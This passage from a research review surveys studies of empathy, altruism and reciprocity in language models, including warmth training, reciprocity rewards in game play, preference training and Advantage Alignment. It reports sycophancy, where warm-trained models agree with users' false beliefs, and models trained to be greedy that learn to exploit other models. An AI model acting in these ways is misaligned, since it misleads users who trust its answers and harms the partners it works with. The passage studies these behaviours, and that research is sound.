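The recipients of the support also gave ratings for six of the questions. Their agreement with the experts was only 0.11, compared with 0.33 for the crowdworkers. Kumar and colleagues suggest that recipients and crowdworkers may both inflate their ratings because generosity seems socially desirable. Even so, the result illustrates the difference between reliability and validity, since experts and a language model can agree about a reply without correctly judging whether it made the recipient feel understood.

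Simpler automatic scores can match human judgements of empathy much less often than a language model does. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) compared several scorers with human judgements of which of two replies was more empathetic. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the human judgement 80% of the time. SocioT Warmth, which measures how much more likely a text is to follow words such as "The friend said" than "The stranger said", agreed only 31% of the time.

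EPITOME, one of the schemes that Kumar and colleagues used, rates "emotional reactions" and "interpretations", which *Agentic Large Language Models* matches to affective and cognitive empathy. Raters see only the reply, so even an accurate rating measures only expressed empathy. They can't tell whether the writer shared the feeling or would have given anything up to help.

### Help at a cost

The dictator game is a simple test of costly help. One player receives money and decides how much to give to another, who can't refuse, retaliate or repay. Because the giver can expect nothing in return, generosity suggests concern rather than reciprocity, although the giver may also be following a norm of fairness or protecting their self-image.

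Language models often give money away in this game, but the amount depends heavily on the prompt. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026), a model gave away an average of 49.1% of the money when prompted to act as a generous person and 22.1% when prompted to act as a selfish one. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), which offered models between $5 and $15, reasoning models gave more when the researchers induced sadness than in a neutral condition, while the effect on other models was weaker and less consistent.

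The sacrifice in these experiments is also hypothetical. A language model has no use for the dollars, and nothing in the experiment reduces a reward it was trained to pursue. The game-playing agents in earlier sections make a more meaningful sacrifice, because an agent that leaves its partner's coin alone gives up a point of its own task reward.

Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, compared how altruistic 24 language models claimed to be with the choices they made. Each model rated itself on 15 statements about altruism and responded three times to each of 17 dilemmas, such as whether to spend a free Saturday relaxing or helping a neighbour move. Andric allowed only a selfish and an altruistic answer because, in a pilot study that included a balanced option, the models chose it every time.

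The models rated themselves at 77.5% of the maximum on average and chose the altruistic answer 65.6% of the time. Andric interprets the difference as overconfidence, but a position on a rating scale and a share of choices are different quantities, so the gap doesn't show that the models overestimated themselves.

Models with higher self-ratings tended to choose the altruistic answer more often, with a correlation of 0.36. But with only 24 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.04 to 0.66, so the data are compatible with anything from no relationship to a fairly strong one.

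The dilemmas also had the model advise a friend, so the friend would make the sacrifice. And the statements were about altruism, not inferring or sharing others' feelings. A better study would give the same models an empathy test and a game in which cooperation reduces their reward, then check whether results on one predict results on the other. No known 2026 study does this, and Andric's is the closest substitute. To detect reciprocity as well as generosity, the game would need repeated rounds and partners who behave differently, so that researchers could calculate a reciprocity index.

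### When the score becomes a reward

Suppose a designer rewards a language model for empathic wording. The model writes several replies, a judge scores their wording, and training makes replies like the highest-scoring ones more likely. If a phrase such as "I can hear how painful this is" raises the score, the model learns to use it, whether or not the rest of the reply helps.

An empathy score based on wording can be valid before training and stop being valid during it. In ordinary conversations, people who write caring words may often be the ones who help. Training on the score rewards only the words, so it can produce many replies that sound caring but don't help. The reciprocity rewards for game-playing agents are less prone to this problem because they depend on what the partner gains or loses.

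Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, trained models on examples of warm replies, without using an empathy score as a reward. *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026 as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's beliefs even when they are false.

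Researchers collected 3,667 chatbot replies from 1,617 real conversations and instructed GPT-4o to rewrite each reply in a warmer style while preserving its content. They then trained five models, ranging from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies.

The original models gave wrong answers between 4% and 35% of the time, depending on the test. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points, and it was larger when the user expressed sadness or a false belief:

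| What the user's message added to the question | Increase in errors after warmth training |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 points |
| An emotion | 8.9 points |
| Sadness in particular | 11.9 points |
| A false belief | 11 points |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

A warm model that agrees with a sad user's mistaken medical belief may score well on validating emotions, but it leaves the user worse off. A model with empathic concern would correct the mistake.

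To check that warmth caused the errors, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. The warm models did about as well as the originals on general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. The warm models also refused harmful requests at similar rates to the originals, so the warmth training had not damaged their abilities generally.

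### A dispute over the cause

Shi and colleagues argue that the training data is mainly responsible, rather than the warmth. Training on chat conversations may make a model worse at short factual questions whatever the tone of the replies. They trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on a larger set of 15,870 conversations from the same source, using either the original replies or warm rewrites. The table shows the change in each model's scores in percentage points, first for the original replies and then for the warm ones.

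| Test | Llama | Qwen | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | −14, +2 | +1, −3 | −27, −23 |
| Common falsehoods | −9, −9 | −9, −6 | −3, −2 |
| Honesty under pressure | −16, −8 | +32, +34 | −26, −11 |
| Trivia | −2, −6 | −5, −9 | −14, −5 |
| Medical questions | −2, −3 | −3, −4 | −10, −9 |

On the versions of the warmth study's tests in the last four rows, the models trained on warm replies did better than those trained on the original replies in seven of the twelve comparisons, worse in four and the same in one. Training on this kind of data can clearly reduce accuracy even without added warmth.

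This doesn't refute the earlier result. Mathematics scores fell by up to 27 points in this experiment, but barely changed in the warm models of Ibrahim and colleagues. The heavier training may have caused general damage that hid a smaller effect of tone. The cold control is also a closer comparison than the original replies in one respect, because the warm and cold replies were both rewrites. Original replies may differ from rewrites in quality as well as warmth.

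A second experiment by Shi and colleagues provides some evidence that training on warm replies can make models less honest. They built two versions of a smaller training set that resembled the test tasks, one with warm replies throughout and one with a tone that varied with the task. With the warm replies, honesty under pressure fell by 23 points in Llama, 9 in Qwen and 13 in DeepSeek. With the varied tone, it fell by 8 points in Llama and 6 in DeepSeek, and rose by 20 in Qwen. The varied set included firm replies to mistaken users, which may explain part of its advantage. On common falsehoods and medical questions, the uniformly warm models did at least as well as the others.

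Together, the two studies give fairly good evidence that indiscriminate warmth can make a model less honest, and weaker evidence that it makes a model less accurate in general. They provide less evidence on whether the sycophancy result would replicate, because the original models already agreed with the user more than 93% of the time on the sycophancy test that Shi and colleagues used, so they had little room to get worse.

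Shi and colleagues also ran the experiment that comes closest to testing an empathy reward. They used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with a reward for empathy plus terms for length and response quality. GPT-4o's average rating of the model's counselling replies rose from 3.59 to 3.92. Honesty under pressure fell from 26% to 20% and trivia accuracy from 35% to 29%, while mathematics performance did not change. These results are consistent with the model learning empathic wording while losing some honesty, but they come from a single preliminary run, and none of the tests measured help that requires the helper to give something up.

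Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement. More recent experiments on four models tested something similar to the second idea. Ordinary warmth training made the models easier to manipulate into giving harmful answers. Training them on warm, calming replies to disagreeable users reduced this problem and preserved the warmth, plausibly because these examples show a model how to be kind without giving in.

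## Teaching language models a reciprocity rule through rewards and preference data

To train a language model to reciprocate, a designer can reward what it does rather than how it sounds. The model can play a game and receive rewards or penalties for its moves, as the small networks in earlier sections did. It can also learn from examples of good choices, or from pairs of replies with the better one labelled.

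### Four rewards for the same game

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) trained Gemma2-2b-it, a small open model from Google, to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0.

The prompt contained the payoff table, both players' previous moves, and the question of which action would earn the highest score. The actions were labelled "action1" and "action2" and the game was not named, so that the model could not simply repeat text from its training data about the prisoner's dilemma. In the main experiments, the partner was either a fixed tit-for-tat program or a second copy of the model learning at the same time.

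Tennant and colleagues compared four rewards:

- Game reward: the model's own points.
- Betrayal penalty: −3 if the model defects after its partner cooperated in the previous round, and 0 otherwise. They call this the deontological reward, after the branch of ethics that judges acts by rules.
- Group reward: the model's points plus its partner's. They call this the utilitarian reward.
- Combined reward: the model's own points, minus 3 for each betrayal.

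Under all four, the model also received −6 for any answer that wasn't one of the two actions.

The table shows which move earns more in the current round. The differences are the same whether the partner cooperates or defects in that round.

| Reward | After the partner cooperated | After the partner defected |
|---|---|---|
| Game | Defecting earns 1 more | Defecting earns 1 more |
| Betrayal penalty | Cooperating earns 3 more | No difference |
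| Group | Cooperating earns 2 more | Cooperating earns 2 more |
| Combined | Cooperating earns 2 more | Defecting earns 1 more |

The betrayal penalty encourages the model to return cooperation, which is only half of tit-for-tat. An agent that never punishes defection can still avoid the penalty entirely. Against such an agent, a constant defector would score 4 points a round while the agent scored 0.

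In this game, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the partner 3. By Wolfe and Plotkin's rule, the partner therefore gains from cooperating only if the model's reciprocity index is above 1/3. A model that always returns cooperation must punish more than a third of defections to exceed that threshold, but the betrayal penalty gives it no reason to punish any.

The combined reward also favours defecting after a defection, because defecting then earns the model more points. A model that considers only the current round therefore does best by playing tit-for-tat. But once two such models are both defecting, neither has an incentive to stop.

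The betrayal penalty is easier to apply than a reward based on the partner's welfare. It needs a record of only one previous move, whereas the group reward and Zhou and colleagues' Reciprocator need the partner's rewards. But someone still has to decide in advance which action counts as cooperation.

### What the models learned

Tennant and colleagues trained each version for 1,000 episodes and averaged the results over five runs. The model trained with the game reward learned to defect nearly all the time, even against tit-for-tat. With these payoffs, cooperation is the best reply to tit-for-tat for a player who values the next round more than a third as much as the present one. The model probably learned to defect because training credited each answer only with the points from its own round.

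With the betrayal penalty, the model quickly stopped defecting against cooperators almost entirely. It also came to prefer cooperation in general, although the penalty gave it no reason to cooperate after a defection, possibly because training made the word for cooperation more likely overall. A model that cooperates with tit-for-tat also sees few defections, so it gets little practice at responding to them.

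The group reward led to mutual cooperation with tit-for-tat. With the combined reward, the model avoided betrayal but cooperated only about half the time across the five runs. A model that had learned tit-for-tat would be expected to do this, because two tit-for-tat players repeat whatever pattern they start in, and the episodes started from random previous moves.

When two models learned together, the results were similar for the game reward and the betrayal penalty, and the models defected slightly more under the other two rewards. So the betrayal penalty can produce cooperation between learners, but these learners, like two Reciprocators, no longer face the original dilemma.

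It's unclear how the model trained on the betrayal penalty treats defectors. Tennant and colleagues report that it mostly defected after a defection in their test games, but in an appendix they don't list it among the models that returned defection more often than chance. The penalty scores cooperating and defecting equally when the opponent has defected, so either result is compatible with successful training.

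### Unlearning a selfish strategy

Tennant and colleagues also trained models on the game reward for 500 episodes, then switched to one of the moral rewards (the betrayal penalty or the group reward) for another 500. The models partly unlearned their selfish strategy, even when two of them learned together. At the end of training they still cooperated less than models trained only on the moral rewards, but they played similarly in later tests.

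This suggests that a designer can repair a selfish model without starting again. But the cooperation might not last, because 500 episodes of the game reward might undo a cooperative strategy, just as 500 episodes of a new reward can undo much of a selfish one. None of the six training schedules in the main experiments switches from the new reward to the game reward, so they don't show whether the cooperation would pass the third test of stability.

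### Transfer to other games

To test whether the behaviour carried over, Tennant and colleagues renamed the actions "action3" and "action4" and had the models play four other games as well as the prisoner's dilemma. The partner moved at random, so the models faced varied histories but not an opponent looking for weaknesses.

The model trained on the betrayal penalty almost never defected against a cooperator in any of the five games. The model trained on the group reward nearly always cooperated, whatever the payoffs. In Defective Coordination, each player gets 4 points if both choose the action labelled "defect", 1 if both choose the one labelled "cooperate", and 0 if they choose differently. The group therefore earns 8 points from mutual "defection" and only 2 from mutual "cooperation", but the model trained on the group reward kept choosing "cooperate". It had learned to favour that action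 instead of working out which one benefits the group.

The same game exposes a weakness in the betrayal penalty. Once both players have chosen "cooperate", the rule forbids the move they would both have to make to improve their payoffs. A rule about a named action can therefore transfer perfectly to a game where it no longer helps anyone.

Several other checks suggest that the models relied partly on labels and positions:

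- When Tennant and colleagues kept the original action names but swapped their meanings, the selfish model looked very moral and the cooperative models looked worse. The models had kept choosing the word they had learned to choose.
- When they reversed both the rows and the columns of the payoff table, the selfish models again appeared more cooperative than the morally trained ones. The models handled smaller changes in the table's order well.
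- When they described the payoffs in sentences instead of a table, the models behaved much as before. With no numerical payoffs, as in a story about two flatmates deciding whether to clean, their choices moved closer to random, although they still leaned in the direction of their training.

The training also affected answers to prompts that described a game with no payoffs. The model trained on the betrayal penalty usually answered "action3", which may mean that it had become cooperative or just that it picked the lower-numbered action.

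An and Du (2026) argue in *MoralReason* that the test games were too similar to the training game to prove that the model had learned a general principle. The label checks support this objection. Tennant and colleagues also left out occasional runs in which the model never produced a permitted answer (about one in six of the early runs), so the method is less dependable than the reported averages suggest.

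A model might learn a more robust reciprocity rule from partners that learn in more varied ways. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) trains models against other learning models in a range of social dilemmas.

### Fine-tuning on calculated choices

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, used examples instead of rewards. They calculated the best choice under a chosen utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome, and fine-tuned GPT-4o to reproduce the calculation and the choice. They trained two agents this way, with 400 examples each.

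The examples came from a sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing, so reciprocity can appear in a single round. An agent's strategy specifies what it will do when it moves first, and how it will respond to cooperation and to defection when it moves second.

The rational agent, or *homo economicus*, values only its own expected payoff. The moral agent, or *homo moralis*, also asks how well it would do if everyone used its strategy:

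moral utility = (1 − *κ*) × own expected payoff, given beliefs about the other + *κ* × own expected payoff if the other used the same strategy

Lu and colleagues set *κ* to 0.5, which weights the two parts equally. Neither utility function contains a reciprocity term, and the researchers explicitly distinguish this kind of moral preference from reciprocity. The moral formula can still lead to the same choices as a reciprocity rule.

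Suppose mutual cooperation pays 75 each and mutual defection 30 each, while a lone defector gets 80 and a lone cooperator 20. The training examples assumed that 33% of first movers cooperate, and that second movers cooperate 28% of the time after cooperation and 11% after defection. An agent that is equally likely to move first or second would then value four strategies as follows:

| Strategy | Own expected payoff | Payoff if everyone did the same | Moral utility |
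|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 36.8 | 75 | 55.9 |
| Cooperate first, then copy the other's move | 40.1 | 75 | 57.6 |
| Cooperate first, but defect as second mover | 41.0 | 50 | 45.5 |
| Always defect | 41.0 | 30 | 35.5 |

Copying has the highest moral utility. If everyone copied, first movers would always cooperate and nobody would have to respond to a defection, so the second half of the formula doesn't depend on that response. The agent's own payoff, rather than a wish to punish, therefore decides how it responds to a defection.

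Lu and colleagues tested the agents on six sets of payoffs. The table gives the agents' average rate of cooperation as second mover, with human results from an earlier experiment for comparison. The last column is the reciprocity index.

| Player | After cooperation | After defection | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 31% | 6% | 0.25 |
| Original GPT-4o | 98% | 2% | 0.96 |
| Rational agent | 0% | 0% | 0 |
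| Moral agent | 89% | 6% | 0.83 |

The original GPT-4o already reciprocated almost perfectly in this game, and the moral training slightly reduced its reciprocity. Most of the reduction came from one set of payoffs, where mutual cooperation gives each player 45, a lone defector gets 90 and a lone cooperator gets 10. With these payoffs, the moral agent cooperated 32% of the time after its opponent cooperated and 38% after its opponent defected, compared with 90% and 2% for the original model.

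This lapse follows from the formula. When one player exploits the other, the pair earns 100 points in total, compared with 90 for mutual cooperation. If both players are equally likely to exploit or be exploited, each earns 50 on average, compared with 45 for mutual cooperation. An agent trained on this utility returns cooperation only when the payoffs favour it, so a designer who wants dependable reciprocity would have to include reciprocity in the utility function.

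The rational agent always cooperated as first mover, even when its stated beliefs made defection the better choice. Lu and colleagues suggest that they had included too many training examples in which cooperating first was best. Neither agent had any memory between games, so the experiment does not show how either would treat the same partner over many rounds.

### How preference pairs could carry reciprocity

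Preference data can express a reciprocity rule without a utility function, but only if the data include the partner's past behaviour. Suppose a partner agent asks the model for its research notes, and labellers compare two replies. One sends the notes, and the other offers to send them once the partner has sent its own. Labellers prefer the first reply if the partner shared its notes last week, and the second if it took the model's notes last week and sent nothing back.

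The replies must stay the same, and only the history should change. If labellers rank sending the notes higher after both histories, the model learns unconditional generosity. If they see only cooperative histories, the data contain no examples of how to treat a partner that defects, which is the same gap the betrayal penalty has.

A designer commonly fits a reward model to such labels with the Bradley-Terry formula, which converts the difference between two replies' rewards into the chance that labellers prefer the first:

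chance of preferring the first reply = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of first − reward of second))

The reward gap between two replies is the natural logarithm of the odds that labellers choose the first over the second. If they choose each equally often, the odds are 1 to 1 and the gap is 0.

A reward model that ignores the history can't learn the reciprocity rule. If half the histories are cooperative, sending the notes wins half the comparisons, so the model gives the same reward for sending them as for not sending them. Giving a higher reward to every reply that follows a friendly history doesn't help, because it raises both rewards equally. The difference between the two rewards has to depend on the history.

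An unbalanced dataset makes this failure hard to notice. If 90% of the histories are cooperative, a reward model that always favours sending the notes matches 90% of the labels. It can look accurate even though it has learned nothing about how to respond to a partner that takes without giving.

### How training can remove forgiveness

Suppose labellers prefer punishing a defection to forgiving it two times in three. The odds are 2 to 1, so the fitted reward for punishing exceeds the reward for forgiving by ln 2, or about 0.69.

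The designer then trains the model to earn a high reward while staying close to its starting behaviour. A KL penalty (short for Kullback-Leibler) measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from their starting values. A weight, *β*, sets the size of this penalty relative to the reward. If training reaches its optimum, the odds between two replies are:

new odds = starting odds × e^(reward gap / *β*)

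The table starts from a model that punishes and forgives equally often. Its last column assumes that two copies of the trained model play each other and one defects by mistake. Neither makes another mistake, and each always returns cooperation. Each retaliation may provoke another until one copy forgives.

| *β* | Odds of punishing | Rate of forgiveness | Average retaliations after one mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
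| 1 | 2 to 1 | 33% | 2 |
| 0.5 | 4 to 1 | 20% | 4 |
| 0.2 | 32 to 1 | 3% | 32 |
| 0.1 | 1,024 to 1 | 0.1% | 1,024 |

At a weight of 1, the model matches the labellers' rate of forgiveness. At 0.1, it almost never forgives, even though the labels and the fitted reward are the same. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on the pairs without a separate reward model, has the same problem because it has the same optimum.

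Small values of *β* are realistic. Tennant and colleagues tried starting values of 0.1 and 0.2, and also tried letting *β* adjust during training. Their rewards were on a different scale, however, which matters because multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing *β* by ten. Stopping training before the optimum would also preserve more of the starting behaviour.

Matching the labels exactly can also be wrong. A two-to-one split in favour of punishment could mean that every labeller wants occasional forgiveness, or that two-thirds of them always want punishment and the rest never do. The best rate of forgiveness also depends on how often partners make mistakes.

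A safer design would make forgiveness depend on the history. For example, labellers could consistently favour forgiving a first defection after long cooperation and punishing a second. A low *β* would then make the model follow this rule more strictly rather than stop forgiving.

### Evidence from preference-trained models

A limited search found no study that trained a language model on preference pairs for reciprocity and then tested it against cooperators and exploiters. Such a study could train one copy of a model on pairs ranked according to the partner's history, and a second copy on the same replies with the histories shuffled. Comparing the two copies' reciprocity indices would show whether the first had learned the rule. Repeating the training with several values of *β* would show whether forgiveness persists.

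The available evidence concerns models that developers trained on demonstrations and preferences for general purposes. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared three stages of training in seven families of small open models. Models at the first stage had learned only to predict text, those at the second had also learned from demonstrations, and those at the third had gone through preference or reward training, which was DPO in four of the families. Copies of each model played one another for 200 rounds in several social dilemmas.

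Liu and colleagues varied how many past rounds the models could see. Averaged over six games, showing the last 40 rounds instead of the last 2 reduced cooperation by 1.2 percentage points in the text-prediction models, 8.1 points after training on demonstrations, and 10.9 points after preference or reward training. The reduction was fairly clearly larger after demonstrations than in the text-prediction models. The further increase of 2.8 points after preference or reward training has a confidence interval that includes zero, so it is weak evidence against preference training in particular.

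In a version of the prisoner's dilemma with the longer history, average cooperation was about 54% in the text-prediction models, 14% after training on demonstrations and 10% after training on preferences or rewards. Cooperation in the text-prediction models barely changed with the payoffs, so they may often have been choosing almost at random. Part of the drop after training could therefore be due to a better grasp of the incentives rather than a loss of goodwill.

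Liu and colleagues suggest that the trained models may stop cooperating after a defection and then not resume. The loss of forgiveness in the worked example would produce this pattern, but they didn't test whether it was the cause.

Their results also show why a designer shouldn't judge preference training by isolated choices. In a public goods game, where players decide whether to contribute to a shared pot, preference or reward training raised cooperation in single decisions by 8.6 points over the demonstration stage. That advantage disappeared in repeated play with the longer history, although the difference varied widely between families.

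In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) found a similar division when they used models to predict human choices. They compared 120 pairs of models, each made up of a text-prediction model and a version of it trained further, usually on demonstrations and preferences. In games with several rounds, the text-prediction model predicted people's choices better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. In one-round games, the further-trained model was the better predictor about four times as often as the text-prediction model.

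Shapira and colleagues argue that the further training favours behaviour people approve of over what they actually do, such as retaliating after bad treatment. In the repeated games, the further-trained models also predicted better in the first round, when there was no history to respond to, and lost this advantage as the history grew. However, the experiment measured prediction, and a model that fails to predict human retaliation might still retaliate when it plays.

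## Advantage Alignment: training language models to answer cooperation and greed in kind

Liu and colleagues compared models that had been through general-purpose training. A more direct way to teach reciprocity is to have language models play social dilemmas against each other and learn from the points they score. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, did this first with ordinary reinforcement learning and then with Advantage Alignment, a form of opponent shaping. Mila's page on co-author *Juan Duque* lists the paper as accepted by *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a peer-reviewed journal.

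### Ordinary training leads to greed

As a control, Piche and colleagues rewarded each player only for its own points. They trained several open Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, on a prisoner's dilemma and two games in which players divide items they value differently. In all three games, every model ended up near the payoff that two greedy players get.

In the prisoner's dilemma, all the models started above that payoff and fell towards it as they trained. In the other two games, which are harder, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy players before falling back, while Llama and Gemma started with low scores and moved straight to greedy play. The evidence that training removed cooperative behaviour is therefore clearest in the prisoner's dilemma, since Llama and Gemma showed little cooperation to begin with in the harder games.

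Selfish learners with very simple strategies usually end up the same way. Training on human text and later training for helpfulness did not prevent this outcome here.

### The three games

Each game lasts ten rounds. The prisoner's dilemma uses Axelrod's payoffs. As in the experiments of Tennant and colleagues, the prompt disguises the game, here by leaving out its name and calling the actions A and B.

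In Split No-Comm ("no communication"), two players divide 10 hats, 10 books and 10 balls each round. An item is worth either 1 or 10 points to a player, and both players see all the values. In every round, each player values one kind of item more than the other does, and they value the third kind equally. Both players state at the same time how many of each item they want. If the requests don't exceed the supply, each player gets what it asked for. Otherwise, they share the items in proportion to their requests. A cooperator asks for all of the kind it values more than its partner does, none of the kind its partner values more, and half of the third kind, while a greedy player asks for everything.

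In Trust-and-Split, the players divide 10 coins and have to talk to divide them well. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and the two hands always differ. Coins are worth 10 points each to the player with the winning hand and 1 point each to the other. Each player sends one message, then both make their requests. They see each other's hands and requests before the next round, so a player can retaliate against lies as well as greed.

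The table gives the points per round that follow from these rules. The Split No-Comm row assumes that the third kind of item is worth 1 point. The Trust-and-Split row averages over winning and losing hands and assumes honest messages.

| Game | Both cooperate | Both greedy | Greedy player facing a cooperator | Cooperator facing a greedy player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
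| Split No-Comm | 105 | 60 | 111.7 | 53.3 |
| Trust-and-Split | 50 | 27.5 | 52.5 | 25 |

A player gains little from greed in the last two games. In Trust-and-Split, a greedy player gets 2.5 extra points a round, while the partner loses 25. By Wolfe and Plotkin's rule, cooperation is therefore the better choice with any partner whose reciprocity index is above 0.1. Ordinary training still produced greedy models, because two models that are both learning to be greedy don't reciprocate each other's cooperation.

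### The update

Ordinary reinforcement learning makes an act more or less likely according to its advantage. Advantage Alignment adds a second term and uses the total, which can be called the credit for the act:

credit = my advantage now + *β* × *γ* × partner's advantage now × my recent gains

my recent gains = *γ* × my advantage one round ago + *γ*² × my advantage two rounds ago + …

The discount factor *γ* gives older rounds less weight, and *β* sets the strength of the added term. When *β* = 0, the update is ordinary training.

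If an agent's recent gains are positive, the added term reinforces actions that help its partner and discourages actions that harm the partner. If they are negative, the term does the opposite. The Reciprocator's reward contains a similar product, but Advantage Alignment adds the product to the learning step without changing the reward.

Piche and colleagues used *β* = 0.5 and *γ* = 0.9 in the prisoner's dilemma. With these values, suppose that cooperating now has an advantage of −1 for me and +3 for my partner, and that defecting reverses both signs. If my advantage in the previous round was +2 and there were no earlier rounds, my recent gains are 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The added term for cooperating is then 0.5 × 0.9 × 3 × 1.8 = 2.43, so the credit for cooperating is −1 + 2.43 = 1.43.

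| What happened before | My recent gains | Credit for cooperating | Credit for defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| My partner treated me well | 1.8 | 1.43 | −1.43 |
| Nothing, as this is the first round | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| My partner treated me badly | −1.8 | −3.43 | 3.43 |

Training on these credits pushes the model towards reciprocating both cooperation and defection. With these numbers, cooperation gets positive credit once the model's recent gains exceed 0.74.

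The added term is zero in the first round, so it does not directly reward a model for cooperating first. Any incentive to do so must come from the model's own advantage, which includes expected points from later rounds. Cooperating first can raise that advantage once the model's partners return cooperation.

An agent's recent gains also show how well it did but not why, much like the record of past rewards in Peysakhovich and Lerer's agent. If the agent gained by exploiting its partner, the update encourages it to help that partner next. If it lost points through its own mistake, the update encourages it to harm a partner that did nothing wrong.

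If *β* is too small, the models drift to greed as before. If it is too large, Piche and colleagues found that agents can increase the added term by making their own advantages negative. Two negative numbers have a positive product, so a model that has been doing badly gets credit for making its partner do badly too. They therefore chose the smallest value that reliably moved training away from greed, which was 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma, 1 in Split No-Comm and 2 in Trust-and-Split.

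Like the weight of the reciprocal reward, these values depend on the scale of the points. Before training, the researchers divided the points by 5 in the prisoner's dilemma and by 100 in the other games.

### Where the product comes from

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) first developed the method with small networks in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*. They derived it by assuming that every agent learns to increase its own return, and that a partner chooses each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of a multiple of that action's Q-value.

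Suppose you helped me three rounds ago, and I want you to help me more often. Under these assumptions, you will if helping me has a higher Q-value for you. That Q-value depends on how you do in the rounds after you help me, and my present act affects those rounds, so I should choose an act that benefits you now. If you harmed me instead, I should make the rounds that follow worse for you. The formula multiplies my advantage in each earlier round by your advantage now and adds up the products. It is an approximation because the derivation leaves out the term that keeps your action probabilities adding up to 1.

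Duque and colleagues also proved, under restrictive conditions, that LOLA's update contains products of the same kind. But LOLA's computational requirements grow with the square of the number of parameters, which rules it out for language models. Advantage Alignment needs only the two players' advantages, which a designer can estimate from finished games.

They also prove that the added term is zero at a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone, because every action the players use there has an advantage of zero. The term therefore doesn't disturb two agents that have settled on reciprocal cooperation. But constant mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so Advantage Alignment has to steer the agents away before they settle on it.

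In the small-network experiments, the agents learned a strategy close to tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma. Duque and colleagues also used a negotiation game, which Split No-Comm adapts into text. In that game, agents trained on the players' total reward did well with each other but kept cooperating with greedy partners. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other and resisted a player that always asked for the maximum.

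### Shared seeds and past selves

To apply the update, a designer has to estimate advantages. For small agents, designers usually train a second network to do this, but such networks have often been unstable with language models. Designers often instead sample several replies to the same prompt and compare each reply's result with the average of the others.

In a game with many rounds, this would mean sampling several continuations from every round. With four continuations at each of ten rounds, one game would branch into more than a million. Piche and colleagues instead run a group of complete games from the same random seed, the number that fixes all the chance events, so the players face the same item values or hands in every game. The researchers then compare the games round by round.

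Suppose a player collects 300, 260, 240 and 200 points from round 5 onwards in four games that share a seed. The player's advantage at round 5 of the best game is 300 minus the average of the other three, or about 67. Good hands don't inflate this number, because the player had the same hands in all four games. But the games may have different histories by round 5, so part of the 67 may come from earlier choices. The researchers list better advantage estimates as a goal for later work.

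The same trained weights play both sides, with one player prompted as Alice and the other as Bob. This saves memory, but a model that plays only against its current self can get stuck in mutual greed. So in half the games, on average, the opponent is an earlier version of the model, drawn from a buffer. Training changes only a small add-on, about 0.1% of the model's size, so each saved version takes little space.

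When the researchers kept the buffer of past selves but set *β* to zero, the models failed to learn cooperative strategies, so the past selves don't explain the cooperation on their own.

### Payoffs with cooperators and greedy partners

Piche and colleagues trained eight agents with Advantage Alignment in each game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents earned close to the cooperative payoff of 3, both with each other and with a program that always cooperates. Against a constant defector, they did slightly worse than another defector would, because they cooperated in the first round. An exact tit-for-tat player would have the same loss, averaging 0.9 points per round over ten rounds instead of 1.

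The agents in Split No-Comm reached about 86% of the full cooperative payoff, and their payoff fell only slightly below the greedy level when they met a player that always asked for everything.

Trust-and-Split requires conversation, so the researchers trained partners instead of scripting them. Training on each player's own points produced greedy partners, which stated their hands honestly and then asked for all the coins. Training on the players' combined points produced cooperators, which earned the maximum with each other but let the greedy partners exploit them. Advantage Alignment agents did well with the cooperators and with each other, and were almost always greedy towards greedy partners. They learned to ask for nearly 10 coins with a winning hand and nearly none with a losing one.

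In one recorded game, Bob asked for all 10 coins in round 6 although he had the losing hand. In round 7, Alice, the Advantage Alignment agent, had the losing hand and also asked for all 10. Bob asked for none in round 8, and Alice went back to asking for none in round 9.

How readily the agents forgive in Split No-Comm is less certain. An early version of the paper described a strategy close to grim trigger, in which one defection can end cooperation for good. In an example from the latest version, the agent is greedy for two rounds after a defection and then cooperates again. Single games can't show how often agents forgive. That rate matters because tests against constant cooperators and constant defectors can't distinguish an agent that forgives from one that never does.

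### An agent trained to exploit

Piche and colleagues also ran a harder test in Trust-and-Split. They fixed one model's weights and used ordinary reinforcement learning to train a second model, Qwen-2.5-7B, against it, rewarding the second model only for its own points.

They ran this test against GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI with about 17 times as many parameters as the learner, and against OpenAI's smaller commercial model GPT-5 nano. The learner found ways to exploit both. Against GPT-5 nano, it did badly at first, began to pull ahead after about 150 training steps, and then extended its lead. The researchers did only one run against GPT-5 nano because they had to pay for each of its replies.

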